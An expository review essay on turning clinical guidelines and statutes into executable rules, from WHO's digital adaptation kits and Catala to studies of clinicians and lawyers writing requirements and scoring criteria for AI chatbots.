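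As a rule of thumb, WHO assumed that about 80% of each kit would suit most countries and that the rest would need local changes. *Implementation of WHO SMART Guidelines-Digital Adaptation Kits in Pathfinder Countries in Africa* (Muliokela, Banda and colleagues, 2025) describes how five countries made those changes. Teams of health officials, clinicians and software specialists adopted, reworded or removed each item in the kits and logged the reason. National authorities then approved the result. Many participants had expected to receive an app and found the kits abstract at first. The paper reports early lessons from the process but doesn't measure whether care improved.

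L3 depends on shared data formats, because one hospital's record might store a temperature as a number and another's as a typed note. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), from the standards body HL7, gives such items a common structure, and CPG-on-FHIR extends it to clinical practice guidelines. According to *Solving pain points in guideline development and implementation using human‐centered design* (Michaels, Chehab and Hangsleben, 2025), CPG-on-FHIR came out of a project that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began in 2018, and WHO builds on it. The guideline's logic is written in Clinical Quality Language, which has ready-made functions for common medical needs. HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1* includes one that returns a patient's age in years.

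Much of this step is automatic. In WHO's draft guide for children in emergencies, a program reads the spreadsheets and generates the L3 files, but leaves each condition's definition empty, with a plain-language comment beside it. A specialist then writes the code for the definition. Shivers and colleagues, who worked on family planning and sexually transmitted infections, had more difficulty with the data. WHO's team had organised the dictionary around questions on a screen, but the FHIR format required it to be organised around facts about the patient. The mappers could not always tell what a term meant, so they too went back to WHO's guideline experts.

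At L4, the WHO's *CCC Newsletter* (2023) reports a pilot of the children's app in Iraq and tests of a version for Cameroon that follows national guidelines.

WHO intends L3 to be testable for fidelity to the recommendations, and inconsistencies in its own drafts show why such testing is needed. The formula on the draft breathing form correctly uses "50 or more", but the help text reads "more than 50". If an infant takes exactly 50 breaths, the software will report fast breathing when a worker relying on the help text expects it not to. The help text still has "more than" in WHO's later version of the form, whose companion file is dated April 2026 (WHO, 2026). In the draft decision table, three rows for symptoms lasting more than 14 days check for a cough of "more than 14 days" but for difficult breathing of "14 days or less", which looks like a reversed test. Other rows are inconsistent about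 whether exactly 14 days is long enough.

WHO labels the later version as not an authorised publication, and drafts exist so that people can find errors like these. None of these errors would crash a program, and a randomly generated patient would rarely expose them, so testers have to try the exact boundary values, such as 50 breaths a minute at 11 months and 40 at 12 months.

Translating a guideline into executable rules once, centrally, should leave fewer chances for error than having every hospital do it. In *Creating implementable clinical practice guidelines*, Shero, Ammary-Risch and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that duplicated translation costs the US health system $25 billion. They describe the 2020 update of the national asthma guideline, for which informatics specialists worked with the guideline's developers on computable versions of the drug recommendations. The need for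 more specific wording still emerged late, while the specialists were building the software and in questions at conferences after release. Shero and colleagues conclude that such specialists should sit on the guideline panel itself. This is reasonable, since a panel can still change its wording before publication, but they did not have a guideline written that way to compare with the asthma update.

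### Older guideline languages and Protocure

Researchers were writing guidelines in computer-readable languages long before FHIR, and these languages represent guidelines in different ways. Arden Syntax, a standard since the early 1990s, treats a guideline as separate modules that each make one decision, such as whether to warn a doctor about a low potassium result. Guideline Interchange Format (GLIF) uses a flowchart of decisions, actions and patient states. PROforma represents a guideline as a set of tasks, with decisions based on weighing the arguments for and against each option. Asbru focuses on timing. Its plans have goals and conditions for starting, suspending and abandoning them, which suits treatments that continue until a test result improves.

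Arden modules were hard to share because each hospital had to write its own links to its records. Shivers and colleagues say that earlier approaches like this one had to be customised at each site because data structures and codes were not consistent.

Writing a guideline in a formal language makes it possible to check by machine whether every patient it covers gets an answer (completeness) and whether any patient gets conflicting answers (consistency). WHO's 2008 manual has problems that such checks can find. Read literally, its definitions of pneumonia and severe pneumonia both require fast breathing, and "cough or cold" covers any child who coughs without it. An eight-month-old with a cough, 45 breaths a minute and chest indrawing, a sign of respiratory distress in which the lower chest wall pulls inward with each breath, would therefore be classified as "cough or cold". Yet WHO (2014)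 describes the established rule as treating chest indrawing as severe pneumonia "with or without fast breathing". The manual also gives no classification to a child who has difficult breathing but neither a cough nor fast breathing, though a nurse would easily resolve both cases.

Protocure, a European research project of the early 2000s, tried this kind of checking on real medical documents. *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (Ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) describes how the project rewrote an American protocol for jaundice in newborns and a Dutch guideline for type 2 diabetes in Asbru, then translated the Asbru into logic. The researchers used KIV, an interactive theorem prover, to try to prove properties that each document ought to have. A theorem prover checks every possible course of treatment in the model, while a tester can only try examples.

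The team found ambiguities, gaps and inconsistencies in documents that medical experts had already reviewed. The team found some of these while rewriting the documents in Asbru, before it had proved anything, because Asbru requires explicit conditions where prose can be vague. Failed proofs were harder to interpret because the fault could be in either the guideline or the team's model of it, and someone with medical knowledge had to decide which.

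Later studies support this. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies and reports that logic checks found inconsistencies and gaps that human reviewers had missed. This is good evidence that encoding a guideline improves it. It is weaker evidence about when to encode it, because a hospital could run the same checks on a guideline it has used for ten years and find the same faults. Patients would have been treated under the faulty guideline all that time, but these studies don't show how many of the faults would have hurt anyone.

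### A nationality law as a logic program

Lawyers have their own founding example. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues at Imperial College London translated much of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language in which each rule is a conclusion followed by its conditions. They picked a new, fairly self-contained statute that courts had not yet had time to interpret. Its first rule, on people born in the United Kingdom, looks roughly like this in words:

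> A person is a British citizen by section 1(1) if
> the person was born in the United Kingdom,
> the birth was after the Act came into force, and
> at the time of the birth, a parent was a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

The program works backwards from a question. To find out whether Anna is a citizen, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions. One condition concerns her parents, so the program may have to apply the citizenship rules again to her mother. If it needs a fact that no rule can supply, such as where Anna was born, it asks the user. At the end it can list the rules it used so that a lawyer can check them.

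The Act also presumes that a baby found abandoned was born in the country to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog handles this with negation as failure, treating a statement as false when the program can't prove it. That fits the foundling rule, because Parliament chose the presumption. Elsewhere, it can lead the program to conclude that a statement is false only because information is missing.

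*Large Language Models and Explainable Law* (Billi, Parenti and colleagues, 2023) unintentionally shows how an executable rule can treat a legal condition as met when nobody has assessed it. The system it describes, CrossJustice, encodes the rights of criminal suspects in Prolog. In one example, an imaginary defendant called Mario faces charges in Poland and doesn't speak Polish. EU law entitles him to a translation of the essential documents, which the state may provide orally as long as this does not prejudice the fairness of the proceedings. The encoded rule treats that condition as met unless somebody enters the opposite as a fact. Nobody did, so the program concluded that an oral translation was allowed. The researchers then had GPT-4, a language model, put the result into plain English, and its explanation stated that fairness "is not prejudiced", although no person had considered the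 question.

Fairness is hard to encode because general words have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought careful drafting couldn't remove this uncertainty, because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and it would be unwise to decide all the unforeseen cases in advance.

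When a rule contains an open-textured word, the programmer can leave the user to decide whether it applies, as the Imperial College program had to do with phrases like "good character". The programmer can instead pick a definition, which gives consistent answers but settles a question the legislature left to officials and courts. A cautious system could also recognise such cases and refer them to a lawyer. Philip Leith made a more basic objection in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), arguing that there are no clear legal rules to formalise, because a rule's meaning depends on how people interpret and use it.

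Leith's objection seems too strong for provisions about dates and amounts, but about right for "reasonable excuse". Medical rules have open texture too. The breathing rule depends on whether a child is "calm", and two nurses could disagree about that.

### Exceptions in Catala

Besides open texture, the order in which statutes present rules makes them hard to encode. Statutes tend to state a general rule and then qualify it, sometimes many pages later, but in most programming languages the programmer has to test for the special cases first. Because the code then follows a different order from the law, it can be hard to find the lines that need to change when the legislature amends a paragraph.

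Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko designed a language around this problem and presented it in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021). One of their examples is section 121 of the US tax code. A person who sells a home can generally leave up to $250,000 of the profit out of taxable income, and for some married couples the limit is $500,000. In Catala, the programmer writes the general limit directly under the paragraph that creates it, and the couples' limit, labelled as an exception, under its own paragraph. The program then picks a value as follows:

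$$\text{limit} = \begin{cases} \text{the general value} & \text{if no exception applies} \\ \text{the exception's value} & \text{if exactly one applies} \\ \text{error} & \text{if two or more conflict} \end{cases}$$

An exception can have its own exceptions. The error in the last line is useful because it stops the program from silently choosing between two provisions that the law hasn't ranked.

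Lawyers and programmers work in pairs to write code in the programming language Catala. They go through the statute together and put the code directly beneath each piece of legal text, so that the lawyer can check the two against each other. When the team encoded the French family benefits this way, it found a bug in the official software that calculates them. This doesn't show how much the pairing helped, because the language and the close rereading of the law might have been enough to expose the bug.

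### When different people encode the same law

If a statute had one obvious translation, people working separately would produce the same program. Several experiments have tested this.

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed during a commute of about an hour and asked 52 programmers, working alone, to write software that would issue speeding tickets. Speed limits are about as simple as laws get, and everyone had the same data and the same limits. Yet some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether to allow a margin, and whether ten seconds of speeding was one offence or ten. One subgroup received a written specification that a lawyer had reviewed, and its programs still differed, but by less. The study comes close to a direct test of writing requirements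 first, although it measured whether the programs agreed, not whether the rules they applied were good.

In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues asked legally trained participants to turn parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. The participants' versions differed at first, but manual and automatic checks on how they used the programming language made the versions much more alike. Other disagreements were about the law, because sentences could be parsed in more than one way and provisions relied on other provisions or statutes. Legal analysis of how a court would read the text could settle many of these, but some had no answer in advance because they depended on the facts of a future case.

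In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues watched fifteen teams turn a bankruptcy statute into a tool for the public. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six also had legal experts. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, and many applied a harsher standard than the law does, but the participants did not notice the errors. This happened even in the mixed teams, where the two professions often misunderstood each other.

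The mixed teams used expert co-design, and including a lawyer clearly wasn't enough to get the encoding right. Catala's developers reported much better results from working in pairs, though they had a purpose-built language, more time and a strong interest in success. Fifteen teams are too few to measure how much a legal expert helps, but they do show that a team's confidence in its own encoding is poor evidence that the encoding is right.

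### Patients with several diseases, and rules that change

Encodings of two clinical guidelines can each be faithful to their source and still conflict when a patient has both of the conditions they cover. Suppose that under one guideline doctors stop aspirin in patients with a bleeding ulcer, and under another they start it after a minor stroke. Each guideline is consistent on its own, but doctors can't follow both for a patient who has a bleeding ulcer and has had a minor stroke.

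Even when guidelines don't directly contradict each other, together they can give one patient too much to follow. Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases*, applied the relevant guidelines to an imaginary 79-year-old woman with five common chronic conditions. Following them all would have required her to take 12 medications and keep to a demanding programme of diet, exercise and monitoring.

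Software can find conflicts between clinical guidelines. In *Mitigation of adverse interactions in pairs of clinical practice guidelines using constraint logic programming*, Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues (2013) turned guidelines into constraints and used a solver to look for a treatment that satisfied two guidelines at once. One of their cases was an ulcer patient who has a minor stroke. If no treatment satisfies both guidelines, the method needs a repair that experts have written beforehand, such as swapping one drug for another, and a doctor still has to decide what to do.

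Writing the repairs by hand becomes laborious as the number of conditions grows, since ten conditions make 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three. Even within one guideline, WHO's draft decision table needs ten rows just to cover chest indrawing in a child with HIV or exposure to it, with and without wheezing or long-lasting symptoms.

Guidelines also change. WHO's older rule, based on evidence from the 1970s and early 1980s, was to send children with chest indrawing to a larger facility for injected penicillin. WHO changed its approach after newer evidence, and its draft decision table now classifies chest indrawing without any severe sign as ordinary pneumonia. The breathing limits stayed the same, so a clinic's software could keep passing every test of the breathing formula while still sending children to hospital under the old rule. Such an update also affects which drugs a clinic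 stocks and what training its staff need.

A legal program must also keep old versions of the law. A court deciding about events in March needs the law as it stood in March, even if Parliament amended it in June, so the program must store the dates between which each provision applied. Like the dates on the kidney tests, these are easier to include from the start than to add later.

In medicine, the updating problem begins before a rule is encoded, because guidelines usually take 18 to 24 months to develop, according to Altammami and colleagues. A "living" guideline would change piece by piece as evidence arrived, and its executable version would change with it. None of the studies in their review demonstrated a validated system that handled the whole process, from finding new research to updating the encoded rule, in a working guideline programme.

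### Language models as drafters

Encoding is slow, skilled work, so researchers have long tried to automate it. Altammami and colleagues' review reports that a 2013 program using handwritten language rules scored about 82% at identifying clinical actions in guideline text and about 72% at identifying the patient's condition. These scores combine the share of relevant items the program found with the share of its output that was correct. An earlier program, applied to a breast cancer guideline, found 72 to 80% of the relevant items, but only 20 to 35% of its output was correct.

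Language models do better on some of these tasks. In a 2025 study in the review, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, sorted 385 statements about drugs and genes into four categories with 93.5% and 92.7% accuracy. Across the review, models did well with clearly structured information and less well with text that needed interpretation, where human encoders also disagree.

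Sorting statements is also much less than writing a working rule. In *From Text to Structure* (2023), Janatian, Westermann and colleagues had GPT-4 draft decision pathways from legislation. In a blind comparison, reviewers rated 60% of the drafts as equal to or better than the ones people had written. Such drafts would save a lot of work if someone could identify the 40% that are worse.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure from outside medicine and law. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary English into a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the original meaning. Those percentages will date quickly. But most of the translations were valid code, and the problem of valid code with the wrong meaning is likely to last longer. A computer will run a rule that requires "more than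 50" breaths, and a reviewer who sees tidy code with a sensible comment may not check the comparison symbol.

When machines draft the rules, people therefore do less drafting and more checking. One option is to produce several drafts independently and send experts only the points where they differ, much as the National Academies suggested for requirements. Language models can produce extra drafts with little effort, although copies of the same model may all misread a sentence the same way. Another option is for clinicians to write the boundary cases before anyone drafts the rule, so that the code doesn't influence their choices. Some developers would rather skip the encoding and let a language model read the guideline as text, which leaves no fixed rule to check.

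### A faithful rule and a safe patient

Suppose a team's code matches the guideline in every case, experts have settled the ambiguous points, and a theorem prover has found no contradictions. As with the kidney-dose software, this guarantees that children with pneumonia get treatment in time only if the domain assumptions also hold.

The breathing rule assumes that the worker counted for a full minute, the child was calm, the age was right, the clinic had the antibiotic in stock, and the mother could give it at home. A proof about the code doesn't verify any of these assumptions. If a worker counts 46 breaths in a ten-month-old who took 52, the software will apply WHO's rule correctly and withhold the drug.

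The guideline also has to be good enough. A system that encoded WHO's older rule perfectly would have kept sending children with chest indrawing for injections and referral after the evidence had changed. In law, a team may encode a rule that isn't actually the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, consistently applied an income-averaging formula that had no proper legal basis.

Encoding a rule faithfully makes it easier to learn whether the rule works, because every clinic applies the same version and a bad result can't come from different readings of the text. ePOCT+'s developers worked with clinical experts to build its decision trees from WHO's childhood guideline and other evidence, but they still had to run trials in clinics to find out how the children fared.

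## Studies of clinicians and lawyers helping to write requirements

A team can encode a guideline or a statute only if one exists. A nationality law defines who is a citizen, for example, but not how a chatbot should answer someone who fears deportation. Somebody has to write that requirement from scratch, and several research teams have recorded how clinicians and lawyers do this.

In these studies, clinicians and lawyers sort example questions, draft rules and try them on a model, write legal memos about invented events, or decide how to score an answer. Most of the studies evaluate this process or the resulting text. Few measure whether the work prevented harm to patients or clients, and none of the main ones compares a system that experts helped to specify with the same system built without them.

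### Sorting legal questions

In August 2023, a team led from the University of Washington asked 20 legal experts how a general-purpose chatbot should respond to legal questions from the public. Twelve were attorneys, and the others were law teachers, students and a researcher. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, and *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports the experts' views.

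The team started with 33 questions, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. It also wrote seven kinds of reply, ranging from a content warning or refusal, through plain information, to a recommended course of action. Each expert worked alone for 10 to 15 minutes on two to four questions, choosing a suitable kind of reply for each and noting what the choice depended on. The experts then compared their answers in groups for about half an hour.

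In one question, the owner of a mobile game company that has millions of American players, sells user data and runs ads asked what the company's legal strategy should be. For the experts, the right kind of reply depended on several details, most of which the owner had not given: whether the company operated in states with privacy laws, whether children played its games, what data it collected, whether its advertisers collected data too, and how it had worded its terms of service.

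Cheong and colleagues counted 25 such features across all the questions and put them in four groups: the user, the question, the AI's abilities and the wider social effects. The user features include facts about the person, such as age, immigration status, location, legal knowledge and access to money or a lawyer, as well as how reliable and how ambiguous the person's account is. The experts stressed that a lawyer questions a client before giving advice rather than simply accepting the client's account. The features are a good source of domain assumptions because the right answer can depend on them. For example, an answer about a lease may be correct in one state and wrong in another.

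The experts generally wanted chatbots to give information but not legal verdicts. Some suggested using the conversation to gather the relevant facts and help people work out what they should ask.

*Case Repositories* then proposes turning the workshop results into cases a model could use. GPT-4 rewrites each question by varying one of the experts' features. For the game company, it produced one version in which the advertisers collected no data, another in which they collected their own, and a third in which they shared it with the company. Members of the public rate possible replies to each version and fix any details that make no sense. A model could then answer a new question by consulting the rated cases alongside its written rules, much as judges consult precedents alongside statutes. Caputo (2026) develops this comparison at length in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. The method was a proposal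 with worked examples, and the team was still looking for a way to tell when it had enough ratings.

### Drafting rules and trying them on a model

Developers already use written rules to shape their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo et al., 2026) studied how domain experts could write such rules, starting with 19 workshops that OpenAI and outside researchers held between January and April 2024. Nine clinical mental health experts sorted example messages into types, then drafted rules for the model's replies and voted on them.

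Example conversations helped the experts a great deal. When they read a message from someone with dark thoughts, they quickly said a model should find out how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had. One expert suggested that the model ask how safe the person felt on a scale from zero to ten.

But the group had no model that followed its rules, so nobody could see whether a rule worked. One expert worried that a rule that looked sensible "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The experts also spent a lot of time on wording, which the organisers thought a language model could tidy up later.

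The researchers built PolicyPad, a shared document for writing rules as a group, to deal with both problems. Each member has a private panel for trying the rules on a model. A member who dislikes a reply can change a rule and generate the reply again. The group can also rewrite the reply, and the software will suggest a rule that would have produced the rewritten version. A short list of quality checks, such as whether a rule is clear about when it applies, keeps the group from dwelling on minor wording.

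To test PolicyPad, Feng and colleagues recruited 10 mental health experts and 12 legal experts and put them in eight groups of two to four. Every group wrote one set of rules with PolicyPad and another with a simpler version that had the same shared editor and model, but no built-in example conversations, quality checks or suggested rules. One set covered conversational tone and the other covered firm safety limits, and groups had 25 minutes for each. The researchers then looked for rules that added something to the Model Spec, Claude's constitution and the principles from the 2023 legal workshops.

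| | PolicyPad | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Rules judged new | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all rules written | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| Typical rating by another group, for importance and for agreement | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |

The percentages imply that the groups wrote about 77 rules with PolicyPad and 55 without it.

Many of the new rules covered when the model should refer users to a person. One mental health group wanted the model to offer empathy but to stop and refer the user to a therapist once the conversation reached specific treatments, such as exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A legal group wanted it to answer "what can I do" and leave "what should I do" to a lawyer. Other rules set out procedures, such as giving hotline details in a crisis with very little other text, and warning users early in a conversation that what they type isn't confidential. Several groups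 also wanted the model to ask for essential facts first. One legal group wanted it to withhold a full answer until the user named a jurisdiction.

Several features of the study make the 40-to-10 result somewhat less convincing. GPT-4.1 screened the rules for novelty before two members of the research team made the final decisions, and those two agreed only moderately at first (Cohen's kappa was 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The groups accepted every rule the software suggested, so a language model wrote some of the text that counted as new. Five of the ten mental health experts had also helped the researchers develop the tool in earlier workshops.

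The experts who rated the new rules saw no difference in quality. Experts wrote the rules in both conditions, so the comparison shows the effect of the software but not the effect of involving experts.

Feng and colleagues propose holding these sessions after a model's basic safety training but before the stages that train it on written rules. In their own test, they put the rules in the model's instructions, which is a retrofit. They describe the rules as rough prototypes and leave making them production-ready to later work.

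### What chatbots did afterwards

The lawyers in both projects wanted chatbots to establish the facts before answering. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how far chatbots now do this. In most US states, only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation, though anyone may give general legal information. The researchers took 65 court cases about people accused of breaking this rule. They used each case to write a first-person account of the client's problem, three requests for help, and scoring criteria that followed the judge's reasoning.

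Of 26,910 responses from 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, 58.4% contained legal advice in this sense, and newer models gave it more often. A language model labelled the responses, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of two human labellers (a kappa of about 0.6).

Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude included an instruction to avoid the appearance of giving specific legal advice. The company dropped that instruction in January 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that June, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. The new constitution may explain much of this gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the two models also differ in size and probably in many other ways.

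Four attorneys each read ten of the conversations, and their main complaint was that the chatbots asked too few questions. A personal injury lawyer noted that car crash victims tend to talk about broken bones, so a competent lawyer also asks about neurological symptoms, which the chatbots had not done. The chatbots told homeowners who wanted to stop a foreclosure sale how to do so, such as by filing for bankruptcy, but never established whether a delay would help them financially.

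Requiring a model to ask questions before it answers would create other problems. An immigration lawyer objected when a chatbot asked about overstayed visas and arrests, because the answers lack the confidentiality that protects what a client tells a lawyer. When users included their location, 21 of the 23 models became more likely to give legal advice. Requiring the model to ask for the jurisdiction could therefore make its answers more accurate but also more likely to cross the line courts have drawn on legal advice. The experts wrote the rules in 25 minutes, which gave them little chance to find such conflicts.

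### From a privacy failure to a purchase contract

Lawyers prefer to study the facts and write a memo on the possible claims, likely outcomes and missing information rather than give an immediate opinion. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Drawing Out Legal Risks*, built their method around this preference. Two lawyers worked with the researchers throughout and helped invent seven scenarios about medical AI. Eight other lawyers each received a scenario in their own field by email, wrote a memo and discussed it in a 15-minute interview. The researchers and the first two lawyers then drew the eight lawyers' reasoning as flowcharts and looked for design decisions that would change the outcome.

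In the scenario they follow most closely, a hospital's record system includes a tool that translates doctors' messages for patients. The tool is supposed to strip out names and health details, send the rest to an outside company's language model, and put the details back when the translation returns. The vendor says this complies with privacy law. A doctor uses the tool to write to a patient in a language the doctor can't read, and it later emerges that the tool was sending health information to the outside company all along.

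The requirement here is that protected information stays with those who may lawfully hold it. The vendor's assurance depends on the stripping step working, and in this scenario it did not. The lawyers' questions led to measures that a hospital could take:

| The lawyers' question | Why it matters | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does a contract cover every use of patient data, including the outside company's? | Without one, the hospital answers for improper disclosures | Make the vendor sign one that does |
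| Has anyone analysed the risk of a breach? | HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires it | Get the vendor's risk assessment and check that it covers the language model |
| Did the hospital require the doctor to use the tool? | A doctor who chose it has a greater duty to understand it | Train doctors and state who is responsible for what |
| Did the patient agree? | The doctor could face a claim for not explaining the risks | Try out the consent wording with doctors |
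| Can the patient show a recognised injury? | Most claims would fail without one | Require error measures that match legally recognised harms |

The last row affects the software. A clumsy phrase and a wrong dose would count equally in a single accuracy figure, so Mansi and colleagues want the hospital to weight translation errors by their likely effect on health. The contract would require the vendor to record these errors, and the hospital would check the measures against what doctors report during a trial. The tool would also regularly report on privacy compliance and give doctors an easy way to report problems.

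These measures begin before the hospital buys the tool and continue for as long as it uses it. The vendor has already built the product by the time they begin, but Mansi and colleagues think the hospital can still influence the design because vendors want the sale. That is probably true for a large hospital chain but not for a rural clinic.

None of the sixteen measures on their list includes a pass mark or a way to test the stripping step, so engineers would have to develop these themselves. For instance, they could put invented patients' names in test messages and count how many reach the outside company.

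Mansi and colleagues accept that the measures deal only with harms the law recognises and do not fully protect patients. In the lawyers' analysis, the doctor is the most likely to be sued, the hospital has the most power to reduce the risk, and the patient would struggle to win a case against anyone. The lawyers' main advice to patients was to refuse the tool.

### Setting targets and writing scoring criteria

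Experts can also change what a team is trying to achieve. In Canada, staff at the British Columbia Cancer Registry read pathology reports to find the tumours they must record. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (Gondara, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from four years of automating parts of that work. Its example of a bad goal is a system that is "at least 99% accurate" at finding these tumours. If only one report in a hundred described such a tumour, a program that flagged nothing would meet that goal.

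Their better version starts from the registry's problem, a two-year backlog, and requires accuracy similar to that of the existing process. In practice, the registry's experts and the machine learning specialists agreed to keep false negatives below 2% and to minimize false positives within that limit. The kidney-dose software also needed a pair of targets.

Gondara and colleagues illustrate the benefit with invented numbers. Suppose the old system sends staff 400 irrelevant reports with every 1,000 relevant ones, and the new one sends 100. Positive predictive value rises from about 71% to 91%. If the new system also highlights the sentences that matter, cutting the time per report from a minute to 30 seconds, total reading time falls from 1,400 minutes to 550. More than half of that saving comes from the highlighting, which an accuracy score would not measure. The calculation assumes that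 staff who read only the highlights catch as many mistakes as before.

They recommend involving experts and users from the start, rather than when a model is nearly finished. Organisations that buy a finished product have few opportunities to do this, but their staff can still evaluate it on local data. The advice is credible because it comes from people who have deployed several systems, but it is based only on their experience. They didn't compare their work with a similar project in which experts joined late, or measure how much harm early involvement prevented.

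Doctors have written requirements on a much larger scale for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models handle conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and the criteria for scoring them. Each criterion describes something a good reply should include or avoid and is worth a number of points, which can be negative. Another model checks which criteria a reply meets.

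Criteria like these are more precise than a general rule to "be safe", and a developer can apply them to each new model within hours. But adding up points lets a reply earn credit while leaving out the most important advice. Suppose a parent asks about a newborn with a fever, and the doctors award 10 points for sending the family to urgent care, 5 for asking the baby's exact age and 5 for plain language. A reply that does only the last two gets half the points. A requirement in Zave and Jackson's sense must hold every time, so meeting other criteria doesn't make up for breaking it.

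Average scores on HealthBench can mislead. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. Those scores are from 2025, and models have improved since, but the attorneys who read chatbot conversations in 2026 still complained that the chatbots failed to ask necessary questions.

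### What the work costs the experts

Published methods tend to make expert involvement look tidier than it is. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) studied it more closely in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*. One of them joined a university team for 12 weeks in 2025 while it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team worked in education, but people in hospitals and law firms would recognise the problems it faced.

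The developers wanted to record real advice sessions between lecturers and the university's teaching consultants, but gave up because this might have damaged the trust those sessions depend on. They staged a few conversations instead, then built a program that played the part of a lecturer, and 18 experts typed replies to it. This produced a little over 130 conversations, too few to train on. The team used a language model to expand them into 1,000 artificial ones and, because it was short of time, did not check these directly before using them.

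The experts also had limited influence on the scoring. In 90-minute workshops, small groups of experts revised the criteria that the developers planned to have a language model apply. Some lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. They could not see how changing a criterion affected the scores, so most of their edits were minor. The team then asked experts to score whole conversations by hand, but this was so tedious that the developers took over, believing they had learned how the experts would judge. Each shortcut was reasonable, but together they left the experts with much less influence over the finished chatbot than a list of participants would suggest.

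The experts also got tired. One could manage only two or three of the simulated conversations at a sitting because the same problems kept coming up. Others worried about how their knowledge would be used. A consultant described handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job. Many were willing to help because they trusted their own university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company.

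Szymanski and colleagues suggest giving experts some training in how the AI works, sending them materials in advance, letting them speak instead of type, and showing them the effect of each edit immediately. PolicyPad already shows the effect of edits immediately, and its users valued this. To address ownership, Szymanski and colleagues propose consent forms that state exactly how the team will use each contribution, licences that limit later use, and credit or shared rights for experts whose knowledge becomes central to the product. They also want experts to review the system at regular intervals, which would have exposed the unchecked artificial conversations. The team they observed did not try most of these remedies, so their effect is unknown.

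Experts' worries about being replaced can also affect the requirements they help write. Feng and colleagues point out that a therapist who describes good practice faithfully may be helping to build a cheaper substitute. They see a benefit in letting experts write rules that stop a model from imitating them, and several groups wrote such rules. But the experts have a personal stake in these rules. Most lawyers who want chatbots to refer people to lawyers are surely thinking of bad advice they have had to correct, but Escher and colleagues cite research showing that complaints about unlicensed legal practice come more often from lawyers than from consumers.

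### When experts disagree, or agree too easily

Different panels can produce different requirements from the same material. The experts in the 2023 workshops unanimously opposed letting a chatbot recommend legal action. PolicyPad's legal groups worked with questions from the same collection but were divided. Some thought such recommendations irresponsible, while others saw no problem, reasoning that a lawyer's professional duties don't bind an AI system.

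The mental health experts disagreed about whether a model should ever act like a therapist. Some would allow it as a stopgap for people on long waiting lists. They also differed on how warm a model should be before it has assessed the user. The therapists and lawyers disagreed more sharply about empathy, which the therapists considered essential and the lawyers found undesirable, so a company can't satisfy both groups with a single chatbot personality.

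Agreement can also be misleading. PolicyPad's participants rarely challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness towards new colleagues. The 2023 workshops reduced this risk by having each expert choose replies alone before the discussion. In the OpenAI workshops, the experts voted on draft rules. Feng and colleagues suggest holding further rounds with conversations written to bring out a known disagreement. For larger numbers of people, they suggest parallel local meetings whose conclusions feed into a national one. They have not tried either idea in their project. Even a good process can't settle a disagreement about values, and it may be more honest to record the minority view and let whoever is responsible for the product decide.

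The panels were also narrow. Both projects recruited partly through personal contacts, and 20 of PolicyPad's 22 experts and 18 of the 20 in the legal workshops were based in the United States. HealthBench's panel, which covered 60 countries, was much broader geographically. Nine of PolicyPad's 12 legal experts were still studying for a degree, although all had at least two years of practical experience. The choice of examples narrowed the discussion further, because PolicyPad's groups started each task with five conversations and were less likely to write a rule for a danger that appeared in none of them.

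### Patients and clients

Hardly any of these studies gave patients or clients a part in writing the requirements. Professionals can partly stand in for them. For example, the experts in Cheong and colleagues' study noticed that advice to travel for medical treatment is useless to someone who can't afford the trip. But they were imagining other people's circumstances, and those people may want something else.

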